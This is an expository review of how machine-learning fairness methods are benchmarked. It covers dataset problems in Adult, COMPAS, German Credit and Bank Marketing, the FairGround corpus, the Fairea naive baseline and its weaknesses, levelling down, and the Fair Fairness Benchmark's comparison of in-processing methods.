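Working state by state raised accuracy by about one point in every row. The thresholds beat LFR in both columns. Nationally, LFR lost 3.0 points of accuracy and shrank the gap by 1.1 points, while the thresholds lost 2.5 points and removed nearly all of the gap. Ding and colleagues conjectured that no method would beat group-specific thresholds on these datasets, because well-tuned tree ensembles probably come close to the lowest achievable error. Cruz and Hardt's later results on such thresholds fit this conjecture.

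The weakest conclusion in "Retiring Adult" is that more data and the passing of time do not reduce disparities by themselves. It is based on a comparison of boosted trees on the 1994 reconstruction with boosted trees on ACSIncome for 2018, which has 32 times as many people. The gap in true positive rates between White and Black people grew from 11.5 to 14.8 points. But the two results come from different prediction problems, because the $50,000 cut-off was a high income in 1994 and a fairly ordinary one in 2018, and the paper's own experiment had just shown that the gaps depend on the cut-off.

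### Rearrest as a stand-in for crime

Adult's labels are at least a reasonable record of what people earned, but COMPAS has a deeper problem because its label records rearrests, not crimes. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argued in *It's COMPASlicated* that this makes the dataset a poor benchmark. Whether an offence leads to an arrest depends partly on where the police patrol and whom they stop.

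In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 people, 40 of whom reoffend. The police arrest 30 of the 40 reoffenders in A and 20 of the 40 in B. A perfect model flags exactly the 80 people who reoffend. Scored against the arrest records, it has an accuracy of 0.85 and appears to falsely flag 10 of the 70 people in A without a new arrest (0.14) and 20 of the 80 in B (0.25). A benchmark using these records would show a fairness gap of 0.11, and any method that closed it would score better on fairness. A model that predicted the arrests exactly would have 100% accuracy and no error gap, although it would miss a quarter of the reoffenders in A and half of those in B.

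The other columns have similar faults. Past arrests, a main feature of risk-scoring tools, reflect the history of local policing. Bao and colleagues quote a former public defender in New Orleans, who explained that a lawyer could learn very little about a Black man from three past arrests, because the police there arrested Black men all the time for trivial things. The race column contains officials' entries, which in one study were inconsistent for everyone except people designated as Black. The sample is also selective, since researchers can observe a new arrest only among people who are not in jail, and bail decisions differ by race.

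*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica made a processing mistake in its two-year recidivism files. ProPublica rightly dropped people with no new arrest who had been followed for less than two years, since they could still have been rearrested within that period. It did not apply the same cut-off to people who had been rearrested, so the files contain too many recidivists and the recidivism rate is artificially high.

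Even if researchers repaired all of this, a fairer score might not produce a fairer justice system, because the score is only advice. Judges can usually depart from it, and many do. Some studies suggest that they do so more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Local authorities decide what counts as high risk, and across the tools in one study, the predicted probability of rearrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10% to 42%. The guidelines for the Public Safety Assessment, a widely known tool, say that nobody should use it to recommend detention, but Cook County, Illinois, adopted it in 2015 and recommended detention for the people with the highest scores. A 0.05 improvement in a fairness measure could disappear at any of these steps.

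Bao and colleagues also describe how benchmark papers can ignore what their data mean. One of them had several times reviewed manuscripts that treated a prediction of high risk as the favourable outcome because the dataset codes it as the positive label. They advise researchers not to use criminal justice data as a generic test of a new method, and suggest that reviewers who want more evidence ask for a well-designed simulation. The true labels are known in a simulation, but the researcher also has to invent the bias. ABCFair, a benchmark from 2024, instead scores methods against less biased labels.

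### German Credit and the missing sex column

Most researchers know German Credit from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), which came with incorrect descriptions of several codes. Ulrike Grömping documented the errors in 2019, and the repository now also hosts a corrected version, *South German Credit* (2019).

Many papers extract sex from the German Credit column that combines sex and marital status. Grömping found that this is impossible, because code 2 covers both single men and women who are not single. A "female" group built from that code contains an unknown number of men. The code table also doesn't list widowed women in any of the female categories. Simson and colleagues found that 10 of the 22 papers they checked on this point reported using sex or gender from German Credit, and Fabris and colleagues list papers that did so after Grömping's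 report came out.

Friedler and colleagues also used sex as a sensitive attribute on German Credit, before anyone had published the correction. Their results for that combination therefore compare two groups that are not men and women, and reanalyzing the same column cannot fix them. Their results for age are unaffected, but the data date from 1973 to 1975, and the bank's bad loans were heavily oversampled to make up 300 of the 1,000 cases, so the base rates and accuracy are poor guides to lending today.

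### One name, many datasets

Two papers that both report results "on COMPAS" have often used different data. Simson and colleagues examined 69 papers that used the dataset, and 59 gave enough information to reconstruct how they had handled race. They had handled it in eight different ways:

- 38 deleted some of the people, most commonly everybody who was neither African-American nor Caucasian;
- 20 kept everybody but merged groups, for example into "African-American" and "Other";
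- 1 used all six recorded categories.

Only two groups were left in 53 of the 59 papers. Asian and Native American people appear as separate groups only in the one paper that used the full data. Small groups were probably dropped partly because they give unstable estimates, but results obtained without them are no evidence that a method is fair to the people removed. Simson and colleagues recommend keeping these groups and reporting the uncertainty.

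Simson and colleagues tested whether choices in preparing a dataset change how models rank. They used Bank Marketing, a record of phone calls in which a Portuguese bank tried to sell long-term deposits. Nine papers had used seven versions of it. The versions differed in which of two files they used, whether the sensitive attribute was age, job or marital status, and which of three ways they divided age into two groups. The researchers trained 13 ordinary models on each version and averaged the results over ten splits. They ranked the models by F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, and by what they call the equalized odds difference. Their formula for that difference covers only true positive rates, so it is the equal opportunity gap.

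The average rank correlation between versions was 0.75 for F1 and 0.04 for the fairness gap, where 1 means that two versions put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. In one run, the model with the second-smallest gap on one version had the second-largest on another. The order was also unstable when the exercise was repeated with the fairness methods from Friedler and colleagues' benchmark, ranked by disparate impact ratio.

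The 0.04 figure probably overstates the effect of careless processing. Some of the versions use different sensitive attributes, and the fairest model by age need not be the fairest by marital status. The true positive rate also depends only on the minority of customers who signed up, so some of the changes in ranking will be noise. Rankings by demographic parity, which uses every customer, were more stable. Still, a reader who sees only the name "Bank" in two results tables cannot tell which of these causes explains a difference between them. Papers often omit the details needed to find out. Half of the 262 prediction experiments did not state clearly which features the model used, and only 39% of all 280 came with source code for the analysis.

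### FairGround

In October 2025 the same three researchers and two colleagues released FairGround, a larger and better documented collection. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a corpus of 44 tabular datasets with a Python package that downloads, processes and splits them. Each processing step has a stated default that users can change, so two studies that report the same FairGround settings should be using the same data.

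The team recorded 35 facts about each dataset by hand, such as the country, the years covered, the licence, the usual sensitive attributes and which label is the desirable one. The package computes another 27, including the share of missing values, the base rate in each group and how well a model can predict the sensitive attribute from the other columns. There are 136 scenarios, each combining a dataset with a choice of sensitive attributes.

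The figure of 44 somewhat overstates the number of distinct datasets, because the corpus lists variants separately. Folktables supplies ten entries, Bank Marketing and German Credit four each, and COMPAS three. Grouped by source, there are 22 datasets, three of them synthetic. Nearly 60% of the entries come from the United States.

The team tested seven fairness methods and a plain logistic regression on every scenario with five random splits, for a total of 5,440 models. They measured how much each method's score differed from the plain model's. A large share of the differences were 0.01 or smaller. LFR, a version of the reductions method and adversarial debiasing (which trains the classifier against a second model that tries to guess the sensitive attribute) tended to rank well, but their positions varied a lot between scenarios and no method was consistently ahead. LFR sometimes failed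 to produce a usable model.

They then tried to predict a method's effect from the computed facts alone. The most useful fact overall was how well a model could predict the sensitive attribute from the other columns. The difference in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others. Users could eventually use results like these to choose which methods to try on a new dataset, which they can't do with a ranking on Adult.

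The experiments are limited as a comparison of methods because they include only one model for each method, scenario and split (5,440 in total), so every method appears at a single point on its trade-off curve. It is also unclear which post-processing method they used. The main text describes the group-specific thresholds of Hardt and colleagues, but a results table calls the method "CalibratedEqOdds", which is a different algorithm in the same toolkit. The finding that post-processing did not dominate is therefore weak evidence about Ding and colleagues' conjecture.

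Few researchers will run 136 scenarios, so FairGround also offers smaller collections. The selection works as follows:

1. For every scenario, record how much each method changed accuracy and fairness, and compute the rank correlation of these changes between each pair of scenarios.
2. Start with the scenario that has the lowest average correlation with all the others.
3. Add the scenario with the lowest average correlation with those already chosen, and remove the other scenarios of the same dataset from the pool.
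4. Stop at a fixed number, or when no remaining scenario has an average correlation below zero.

The procedure is based on the idea that a second dataset adds little if every method behaves much the same on it as on the first. With a limit of five scenarios, it picks two folktables tasks, a heart disease dataset, US mortgage applications and New York police stops. Without the limit, it picks 22.

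A weakness of this rule is that it may favor small datasets, because their scores are noisy and noise correlates with nothing. Its second pick, the heart disease dataset, has only 303 people. The larger collection's 22 scenarios come from 12 sources and include three versions each of German Credit and COMPAS, because the rule against repeats treats variants as separate datasets.

FairGround's most direct evidence on the old datasets is a table of which methods ever have the smallest fairness gap. Across the whole corpus, each of the seven methods does so somewhere on at least one of the two fairness measures. Feldman's repair, the post-processing method and GerryFair, which aims at fairness for many overlapping subgroups, never do so on Adult, COMPAS or German Credit. Part of this difference arises because a large corpus gives every method more chances to win by luck. Still, a researcher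 who tested only on those three datasets would have had no reason to recommend any of these three methods.

### Keeping the old datasets for comparison

Researchers usually answer these criticisms by saying that a new method has to be comparable with earlier ones, which were tested on Adult and COMPAS. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), for example, acknowledges Bao and colleagues' objections but reports results on COMPAS "only as a technical comparison" with an earlier paper whose method it improves. Bao and colleagues point out that reviewers add to the pressure, since authors who leave out a customary dataset risk rejection and may have less than a week to add an experiment a reviewer requests.

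Comparing new results with published ones assumes that both come from the same data. This is often false, given eight ways of handling race in COMPAS and seven versions of Bank Marketing in nine papers. When a paper doesn't describe its features, readers can't check. In either case, figures copied from an old results table can't be used for comparison, and the author has to rerun the old method on the same rows and splits as the new one.

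Once an old method is running, it can usually run on folktables as well. An old dataset is still useful for checking that the rerun reproduces the published result, but one is enough, and the conclusions can rest on other datasets. Slow methods may take too long on the national folktables datasets, which have up to 3.2 million rows, but a single state's data are far smaller.

The harm from using an old dataset also depends on what is wrong with it. Adult is still usable as one task among several, preferably with more than one income cut-off. COMPAS can support a narrow technical comparison like the one in *Beyond Incompatibility*, but not a claim about courts. Results by sex on German Credit are useless even for comparison with past papers, because those papers' results are wrong in the same way.

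So far, researchers have mostly added newer datasets without dropping the old ones. Among fairness papers from two major conferences in 2023, Simson, Fabris and Kern found that 13 used Adult, 10 used folktables, 8 used COMPAS and 4 used German Credit. A newer dataset is not necessarily a useful test, because a fairness method has little to correct if the plain model's disparity is small or changes with every split. The Fair Fairness Benchmark, also from 2023, checked which datasets show stable disparities.

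## Fairea: comparing methods with a deliberately naive baseline

Even with good data, a fairness method's result needs a baseline, because a smaller gap may only mean that the method has made the model worse. *Fairea* (Hort, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proposed making the model worse on purpose and measuring how much the gap shrinks. Any serious method should do better than this. The test comes from software engineering, where researchers treat unfairness as a kind of bug, and it is now commonly used as a baseline there.

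### Making a model worse on purpose

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, applied Fairea on a larger scale and describe how it works:

1. Train an unconstrained model and record its accuracy and its fairness gap.
2. Choose 10% of its predictions at random and overwrite them with the majority class, which is the more common label in the data. Record accuracy and gap again, then do the same with 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%.
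3. Plot accuracy against the gap and join the points. This line is the baseline.
4. Plot a fairness method's result on the same axes and see which of five regions it falls in.
5. If the result is in the "good" region, draw one vertical and one horizontal line from it to the baseline and measure the area they enclose. A larger area means a better trade-off.

| Region | Accuracy, compared with the unconstrained model | Fairness gap |
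|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | Smaller |
| Good | Lower, but above the baseline | Smaller |
| Poor | Lower, and below the baseline | Smaller |
| Inverted | Higher | Larger |
| Lose-lose | Lower | Larger |

A little algebra gives the average baseline without any experiment. Suppose that the unconstrained model has accuracy a, that the majority class makes up a share q of the labels, and that the researcher overwrites a fraction m of the predictions. The untouched predictions are right with probability a and the overwritten ones with probability q, so

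expected accuracy = (1 − m) × a + m × q

Now take a group whose approval rate is r. The overwritten predictions approve everybody or nobody, depending on which class is the majority, so they have an approval rate c of 1 or 0. The group's new approval rate is (1 − m) × r + m × c. Because c is the same for both groups, it cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other:

expected gap = (1 − m) × original gap

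The same reasoning applies to true and false positive rates, so the equal opportunity and equalized odds gaps shrink by the same factor. On average, then, the baseline is a straight line from the unconstrained model to a point with no gap and an accuracy of q.

In the loan example, a is 0.85, q is 0.75 (the share of applicants with the unfavourable label) and the demographic parity gap is 0.20. With m = 0.5, the bank replaces half of its decisions with rejections. Accuracy falls to 0.80 and the gap to 0.10. Method M has the same gap with an accuracy of 0.83, so it lies in the good region, 0.03 above the baseline. At M's accuracy, the baseline has a gap of 0.16, which is 0.06 larger than M's. The vertical and horizontal lines from M to the baseline form a triangle with it, with an area of ½ × 0.03 × 0.06 = 0.0009.

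The code in Hort's public Fairea repository normalises the results before computing the area. If both axes are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 between the two ends of the baseline, M's area is 0.045. A method in the good region can then have an area of at most 0.5, when it removes the whole gap and loses almost no accuracy.

The bank could adopt any policy on the baseline. For m = 0.5, it would toss a coin for each applicant and reject everyone who gets heads without reading the application. Doing worse than this, as a method in the poor region does, is a serious failing, but reaching the good region only requires doing better than such a random policy.

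Overwriting predictions with the majority class makes the baseline somewhat harder to beat, because it loses less accuracy than the alternatives. According to the repository, Hort and colleagues tried three rules for overwriting predictions: always 0, always 1, and a random class. For the loan model at m = 0.5, all three reduce the average gap to 0.10, but accuracy is 0.80 with rejections (the majority class), 0.675 with random decisions and 0.55 with approvals.

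### Results in 2021 and 2022

Hort and colleagues tested 12 methods from machine learning research with this baseline. They measured the trade-off between accuracy and two gaps, the demographic parity gap and the average odds gap, which is the mean of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. Methods were ineffective in 49% of cases, including 15% where they reduced the gap but fell below the baseline and 34% where they lowered accuracy and widened the gap.

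Chen and colleagues thought that existing comparisons covered too few methods and too few measures. Their study has these parts:

- 17 methods, of which 15 came from the machine learning community and two, Fairway and Fair-SMOTE, from software engineering. The 17 include variants, and there are 12 distinct methods.
- Eight tasks from five datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank Marketing and MEPS, a US survey of medical care.
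- Seven models: logistic regression, an SVM, a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees trained on random samples of the data) and four neural networks.
- 11 measures of predictive performance and four of fairness.

This leaves 938 combinations of method, task and model, because one method could not run on two of the tasks. Chen and colleagues ran each combination 50 times, with a new random split each time. To decide whether a method had changed a measure, they compared its 50 scores with the unconstrained model's 50 using the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether one set of scores tends to rank above the other.

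They found that predictive performance fell significantly in 53% of cases on average, and accuracy fell in 66%. Fairness improved significantly in only 46% of cases, and both performance and fairness got worse in 25%. No method was best in every scenario. Fairway came first most often, but in only 30% of scenarios.

The 46% is an average over four fairness measures. The demographic parity gap shrank in 59% of cases, the equal opportunity gap in 52% and the average odds gap in 50%, but the difference in error rates between groups shrank in only 24%. Few of the methods aim to reduce that difference. Without it, the average would be about 54%, which is still poor for methods designed to reduce gaps.

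Some of the 25% also comes from scoring methods on goals they did not have. Reject option classification, a post-processing method, changes the decisions the model is least sure about in favour of the disadvantaged group. Chen and colleagues ran it in several versions:

| Version aims at | Lose-lose when scored on demographic parity gap | Lose-lose when scored on average odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 1.3% | 22.6% |
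| Average odds | 32.0% | 17.3% |

Both versions had far fewer lose-lose results on the gap each one targeted. A developer who knows which gap matters and uses a method that targets it will therefore do better than the overall figure suggests.

Chance can also produce a lose-lose rate of 25%. Chen and colleagues counted each run as a separate case and compared it with a baseline averaged over many runs. If a method did nothing, its accuracy and its gap would still each land a little above or below the average in each run, depending on the random split. If the two varied independently, about a quarter of the runs would be lose-lose and another quarter win-win. An overall rate of 25% is therefore weak evidence that methods do harm. Rates far from 25% are more informative. Reweighting, which gives each training example a weight so that group and label look unrelated, was lose-lose in 12% of cases,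 while one version of calibrated equalized odds, a post-processing method, was lose-lose in 68%.

The significance tests do not have this problem, because they compare whole sets of 50 runs. But all 50 splits divide up the same people, so a significant result shows that the method had an effect on this dataset and is only weak evidence about a new sample of people. With 50 runs, a test can also detect differences too small to matter. Chen and colleagues therefore measured the size of the effects. They found a large drop in performance in 42% of cases, so most of the drops counted in the 53% were large.

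#### Two winners from one tool

The best method under Fairea depends on whether methods are compared by region alone or also by area. Reweighting did best by region, with 77% of its cases either win-win or good. Chen and colleagues also ranked the methods in each scenario, first by region and then by area within the good region. Fairway came first most often in this ranking (30% of scenarios), followed by Feldman's repair (27%), while reweighting came first in only 13%.

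The first score counts how often a method clears a low bar, while the second counts how often it ranks first, so a method that always came second would score zero. A developer who has to pick one method for many applications without testing each would prefer the first score. If there is time to test several methods on the data at hand, the second score is a better guide to which ones are worth trying.

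The best method also varied a lot by task, which an average over tasks would hide. Optimized pre-processing, which alters features and labels according to learned probabilities, was best in 77% of scenarios on COMPAS with sex as the sensitive attribute, but it was never best on Adult or German Credit.

Fairway's lead may come partly from ordinary tuning. It includes a search for models that are both accurate and fair, while Chen and colleagues ran logistic regression, the SVM and the random forest with scikit-learn's default settings. Schelter and colleagues had criticised Friedler and colleagues for a similar imbalance.

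### Where the baseline breaks down

Default settings affect the baseline itself, because the line starts at the unconstrained model. If tuning raised the loan model's accuracy from 0.85 to 0.87 and left its gap at 0.20, the baseline at a gap of 0.10 would rise from 0.80 to 0.81, and a method with that gap and an accuracy of 0.805 would drop from good to poor. Wins are even more sensitive, since a method that reached 0.86 with a gap below 0.20 would be win-win against the untuned model but only good against the tuned one.

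Class balance matters more, because the baseline can lose at most the difference between the unconstrained model's accuracy and the majority class's share of the data. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (Xiao, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports the accuracy of plain logistic regression on several common datasets, and the accuracy lost by halving the fairness gap through random overwriting can be calculated directly from those figures. The Default dataset covers credit card clients, some of whom missed payments.

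| Dataset | Majority share | Accuracy of plain logistic regression | Accuracy the baseline loses by halving the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 54.9% | 68% | about 6.5 points |
| Adult | 76.1% | 82% | about 3 points |
| Default | 77.9% | 81% | about 1.5 points |
| MEPS 2015 | 82.8% | 86% | about 1.5 points |

A method that halves the gap and loses two points of accuracy is rated "good" on COMPAS and Adult and "poor" on the other two datasets. Each rating is reasonable for its own dataset. On Default, for example, two points are most of the model's accuracy gain over always predicting the majority class. But the share of good results cannot be compared across datasets, and an average over several datasets depends on which ones the researcher included.

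Chen and colleagues found the worst trade-offs on Bank Marketing, where 87% of people have the majority label, and good ones on COMPAS, where 55% do. They concluded that the methods struggle with imbalanced data, partly because classification is easier on balanced data. The baseline alone would produce the same pattern, because it is much easier to beat where its accuracy falls steeply, as it does on balanced data. Both causes may contribute, but region counts cannot separate them.

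The slope also depends on the size of the original gap. In the loan example, the baseline loses half a point of accuracy for each point of gap it removes. If the unconstrained model has no gap on some measure, as with the loan model on equal opportunity, any change a method makes can only count as inverted or lose-lose. If the model is no more accurate than the majority share, the baseline is flat, and every loss of accuracy counts as poor.

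At the far end of the line, where m is 1, everybody gets the same decision and all the gaps that Fairea uses are zero. Some other measures behave differently there:

- Measures of performance on a single class can improve as the model gets worse. If the bank rejects everyone, it correctly rejects all future defaulters, so the recall of the unfavourable class (the share of its members that the model identifies) rises to 1. The "baseline" then gains performance and fairness together, and there is no trade-off to beat. Chen and colleagues therefore kept only five of their 11 performance measures for Fairea, all of which cover both classes.
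- The gap in error rates does not go to zero. The loan model errs on 23% of group A and 7% of group B, a gap of 0.16. If the bank rejects everyone, it errs on everybody with the favourable label, 35% of A and 15% of B, and the gap grows to 0.20. Chen and colleagues found the same effect in their data and dropped this measure too, going from 1,120 baselines to 840.

The choice among the five performance measures changes how hard the test is to pass. Macro recall, the average of the recall of the two classes, is 0.5 for any model that always gives the same answer, however the classes are balanced. The loan model has a macro recall of about 0.77, so the baseline can fall by 0.27, compared with 0.10 for accuracy. Chen and colleagues found 59% of cases to be win-win or good when they measured macro recall against the demographic parity gap, and 42% when they measured accuracy against the average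 odds gap. The steeper baseline for macro recall plausibly helped more methods pass.

Fairea's largest limitation is its weak baseline. If group-specific thresholds reached an accuracy of 0.84 at M's gap, they would beat M, but Fairea would put both in the good region. Its area measure ranks them correctly (0.0016 against 0.0009), but only if someone runs the thresholds as a competing method. Fairea filters out methods that nobody should use. To learn whether M is worth the trouble, a developer needs a stronger simple baseline, and group-specific thresholds are the obvious choice.

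Fairea's comparison is also valid only if accuracy on the recorded labels is the right thing to measure. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, name Fairea and the study by Chen and colleagues among the comparisons that both train and test on biased data. They took real datasets with little discrimination, added a known bias to the training data, and found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy when they tested the models on data without that bias. If the recorded labels are biased, Fairea's poor region would contain some methods that look bad only because they disagree with those labels. Identifying these methods requires knowing what unbiased labels would look like, which is rarely possible outside such an experiment.

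### Who loses when a gap closes

Fairea scores a method by its accuracy and its gap, and many different sets of decisions share the same two numbers. The bank could halve its gap in any of the four ways below, and the first three match method M on both numbers.

| Policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 150 | 50 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| M, only cutting approvals in A | 100 | 50 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
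| M, moving approvals from A to B | 125 | 75 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| M, only adding approvals in B | 150 | 100 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Fairea's baseline at m = 0.5 | 75 | 25 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

All three versions of M have the same region and area, but they are very different for group B. The first doesn't help its members, and the baseline is worse still, since it halves B's approvals too. Philosophers and computer scientists call this "levelling down", making groups more equal by harming the better-off group, or everyone, without helping the worse-off.

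Whether the baseline levels down depends on the data, so it is not a single neutral reference point. In Adult, Bank Marketing and MEPS, the majority label is unfavourable, so overwriting predictions with it takes good outcomes away from both groups. In German Credit and COMPAS, the majority label is favourable (good credit and no rearrest), so overwriting gives more good outcomes to both groups.

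Earlier studies found that fairness methods for images and text often level down. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first author as the 2022 study, tested whether this also happens with tabular data. It applied eight methods to 32 tasks with one sensitive attribute, 20 times each, and examined the two groups separately instead of the gap between them.

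| Measure | Fell significantly for the better-off group | Rose significantly for the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 52.0% of 256 cases | 64.1% |
| True positive rate | 50.8% | 55.5% |
| False positive rate | 45.7% | 60.9% |

The worse-off group's approval rate fell in only 3.1% of cases. So tabular methods mostly help the group they are meant to help, but they usually leave the other group somewhat worse off. The pattern was similar for all eight methods and for groups defined by two attributes at once. With two attributes, the best-off of the four groups lost approvals in 48.8% of cases and the worst-off gained them in 67.9%.

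Chen and colleagues suggest that overfitting explains the difference from images and text. According to earlier work on images, large models fit their training data almost perfectly under a fairness constraint and then fail to generalise, so every group does worse on new data. The tabular models, by contrast, misclassified 9% of their training data, and the methods had the same effects on training data as on test data. The explanation is reasonable, but the study did not test it, for example by training much larger models on the same tables.

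They call the pattern "zero-sum", which is slightly too strong. In a zero-sum exchange, one side's gains equal the other's losses, but MirrorFair, the method they consider the best available, raised the overall approval rate by 0.023 on average. The choice is zero-sum for a bank with a fixed number of loans, or any organisation that can select only so many people, but not for a court deciding whom to release.

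Chen and colleagues applied MirrorFair only to the worse-off group, leaving all other decisions alone, to test whether that group could gain without a loss to the other. MirrorFair trains a second model on data in which the sensitive attribute is flipped, and combines the two models' predictions. Compared with the standard version, the one-sided version kept the better-off group's approvals higher in 19 of the 32 tasks. The worse-off group did equally well in nearly all of them. Accuracy differed in only four tasks, and each version was more accurate in two. The overall approval rate rose by 0.033 with the one-sided version and by 0.023 with the standard one.

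Much of this is true by construction, because the better-off group keeps its original decisions. The one-sided version had a larger demographic parity gap than the standard version in 16 tasks and a smaller one in only one. It also approved more people, with lower precision in six tasks and higher in none, and somebody has to bear the losses from the extra approvals. Still, a benchmark that ranks methods by their gaps will favor the standard version, even though nobody in either group is worse off under the one-sided version.

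Chen and colleagues also tried a simpler method with group-specific thresholds. It kept the better-off group's threshold and lowered the other group's until both had the same approval rate. They dropped it because it was significantly less accurate than MirrorFair in 24 of 32 tasks. But it also had a smaller demographic parity gap than MirrorFair in 19 tasks. They were comparing one method at full strength with another at a moderate setting, so the result is no evidence that thresholds are worse at the same gap.

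### Fairea as a scoreboard

Researchers soon began to use Fairea to promote new methods. *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy (2023)*, which repairs unfair models with automated machine learning, uses the five regions to argue that most existing techniques make poor trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. In *Towards Fair Machine Learning Software*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report that their method outperformed the best existing ones in 84.6% of cases, as measured with a benchmarking tool of this kind.

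Other papers extended Fairea to people who belong to several groups at once. *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes (2023)* builds a separate baseline for every combination of dataset, model and pair of measures. The gap is usually measured between the best-treated and worst-treated subgroups, for example white men and non-white women. Random overwriting pulls every subgroup towards the same rate, which shrinks this gap by the same factor of 1 − m, so the baseline works unchanged. *Diversity Drives Fairness (2024)* introduced a method called FairHOME and tested it on 30 pairs of measures. FairHOME beat the baseline in 87.7% of cases and was lose-lose in 3.8%, while earlier methods were lose-lose in 6.4% to 29.2%.

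The margins have become small, as the method that Xiao and colleagues proposed in December 2025 shows. It changes the group recorded for some people in the training data so that group and label are no longer correlated. In the loan example, the bank would record about 67 of the 175 people in group A who have the favourable label as members of group B, which would give both groups a base rate of 25%. A second version searches for the share of people to reassign that gives the best mix of performance and fairness.

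Xiao and colleagues tested both versions with six models on ten tasks. The two versions beat Fairea's baseline in 79.2% and 79.9% of cases, compared with 76.7% for MirrorFair and 61.9% for LTDD, a method that removes biased parts of features.

The gap between 79.9% and 61.9% probably reflects a real difference. The lead of about three points over MirrorFair is harder to interpret because four of the ten tasks come from two consecutive years of the same medical survey, so a method that suits that survey gains a lot. Xiao and colleagues' results table also seems to have the COMPAS and Default results of two models swapped, since it lists their accuracy on COMPAS as about 0.81, while the other four models score between 0.65 and 0.68. A swap of labels would not change the averages, but it makes the table risky to reuse.

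Percentages from different papers are even less comparable. FairHOME's 87.7%, reweighting's 77% in the 2022 study and the 79.9% here come from different datasets, models and measures, and the baseline is easier to beat on some of these than on others. If each run counts as a case, a method that does nothing would beat the baseline between 25% and 50% of the time, not 0%. Papers that use Fairea could make their percentages easier to interpret by also reporting the score of a do-nothing method.

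Two of Fairea's four authors, Hort and Federica Sarro, have since worked with a different way of comparing methods in *FairRF* (d'Alosio, Moussa and colleagues, 2026). The method searches over the settings of a random forest and flips the sensitive attribute of some people in the training data. It returns a set of models, ranging from more accurate to fairer, and the user chooses among them. The researchers used grid search to tune the ordinary classifiers they compared it with, which removes the objection about default settings.

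The FairRF evaluation compared FairRF with five established methods by pooling all results into one Pareto frontier and counting how often each method appeared on it. Reweighting with logistic regression did best for demographic parity, and the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues, applied to random forests, did best for average odds. There was no clear winner for equal opportunity. The count favours methods that return many models, as FairRF does, because each extra model is another chance to reach the frontier. Reweighting's result on demographic parity is more convincing because it did best despite this bias, and it also had the best region score in the 2022 study.

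## The Fair Fairness Benchmark: tuning methods and comparing whole trade-off curves

Most of the studies so far judged a fairness method at one setting of its trade-off parameter, or at the best of a few. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB* (Fair Fairness Benchmark), ran most methods at 10 to 15 settings each to show the whole curve of accuracy against fairness. FFB covers only in-processing methods, because many new ones for neural networks had appeared without a systematic comparison, and models trained this way usually don't need to know a person's group to make a decision.

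Han and colleagues begin with a table of accuracies from five earlier papers on fairness methods. The figures differ by up to 0.17 on Adult and 0.09 on German Credit. One Adult figure is about 0.68, which is worse than the 0.76 or so that predicting a low income for everybody would score. They blame inconsistent preprocessing and splits, but that is probably only part of the explanation, since the table doesn't show how strongly each paper enforced fairness. Either way, nobody can rank the five methods from these figures.

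The Fair Fairness Benchmark has 14 datasets, ten tabular and four of face photographs. Five of the tabular datasets are the folktables census tasks, and three of the image datasets use the same collection of celebrity photographs, CelebA. Every tabular dataset gets the same preparation (scaled numerical features and one-hot encoding) and the same small neural network. Han and colleagues trained 45,079 models in total, which took 14,428 GPU-hours.

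### How the compared methods work

All the methods add something to the training objective of an ordinary neural network. The trade-off parameter λ sets how much it counts.

Gap regularisation adds the fairness gap itself. Approval rates change in jumps as people cross the threshold, which makes them hard to optimise, so the method uses average scores instead:

training loss = prediction loss + λ × |average score in group A − average score in group B|

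As with the covariance constraint by Zafar and colleagues, equal averages don't guarantee equal approval rates.

Prejudice Remover is the method by Kamishima and colleagues that Friedler and colleagues had tested with logistic regression. It penalises mutual information, which measures how much a person's prediction reveals about their group.

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares people in pairs. One table, K, records how similar the scores of each two people are, and another, L, records whether the two belong to the same group. The penalty is

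HSIC = trace(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

where n is the number of people and H is a matrix that subtracts the averages. The value is large if people with similar scores tend to share a group. With a suitable measure of similarity, it is zero in the population only if score and group are fully independent, so the penalty also catches differences that leave the averages equal.

Adversarial debiasing trains a second network, the adversary, to predict a person's group from the classifier's output. The classifier's training rewards accurate predictions and penalises outputs that help the adversary. LAFTR (learning adversarially fair and transferable representations) first turns each person's features into an intermediate representation, and its adversary predicts the group from that instead. Its loss has a third term, which penalises errors in reconstructing the original features from the representation.

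### What the 45,079 runs found

Han and colleagues divided each model's accuracy and fairness gap by those of the unconstrained model so that they could put several datasets into one plot. In the loan example, method M would have a relative accuracy of 0.83/0.85 = 0.98 and a relative gap of 0.10/0.20 = 0.50. The plots cover 27,568 runs.

HSIC had the best trade-off overall, although earlier papers had rarely used it as a baseline. It was strongest on tabular data and weaker than other methods on images. Han and colleagues judged this ranking from plots, without computing a score or running a significance test. The plots show the demographic parity gap and a stricter version that compares the groups' whole score distributions. HSIC penalizes any dependence between score and group, which suits the stricter measure particularly well, so its lead may be smaller when fairness is measured by equal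 opportunity.

For most methods, a larger trade-off parameter λ gave a smaller gap, so users can control the trade-off. The exception was adversarial debiasing, whose results were scattered across the plots without forming a curve and did not change dependably with λ. When Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on text from online comments, changing λ hardly affected the demographic parity gap.

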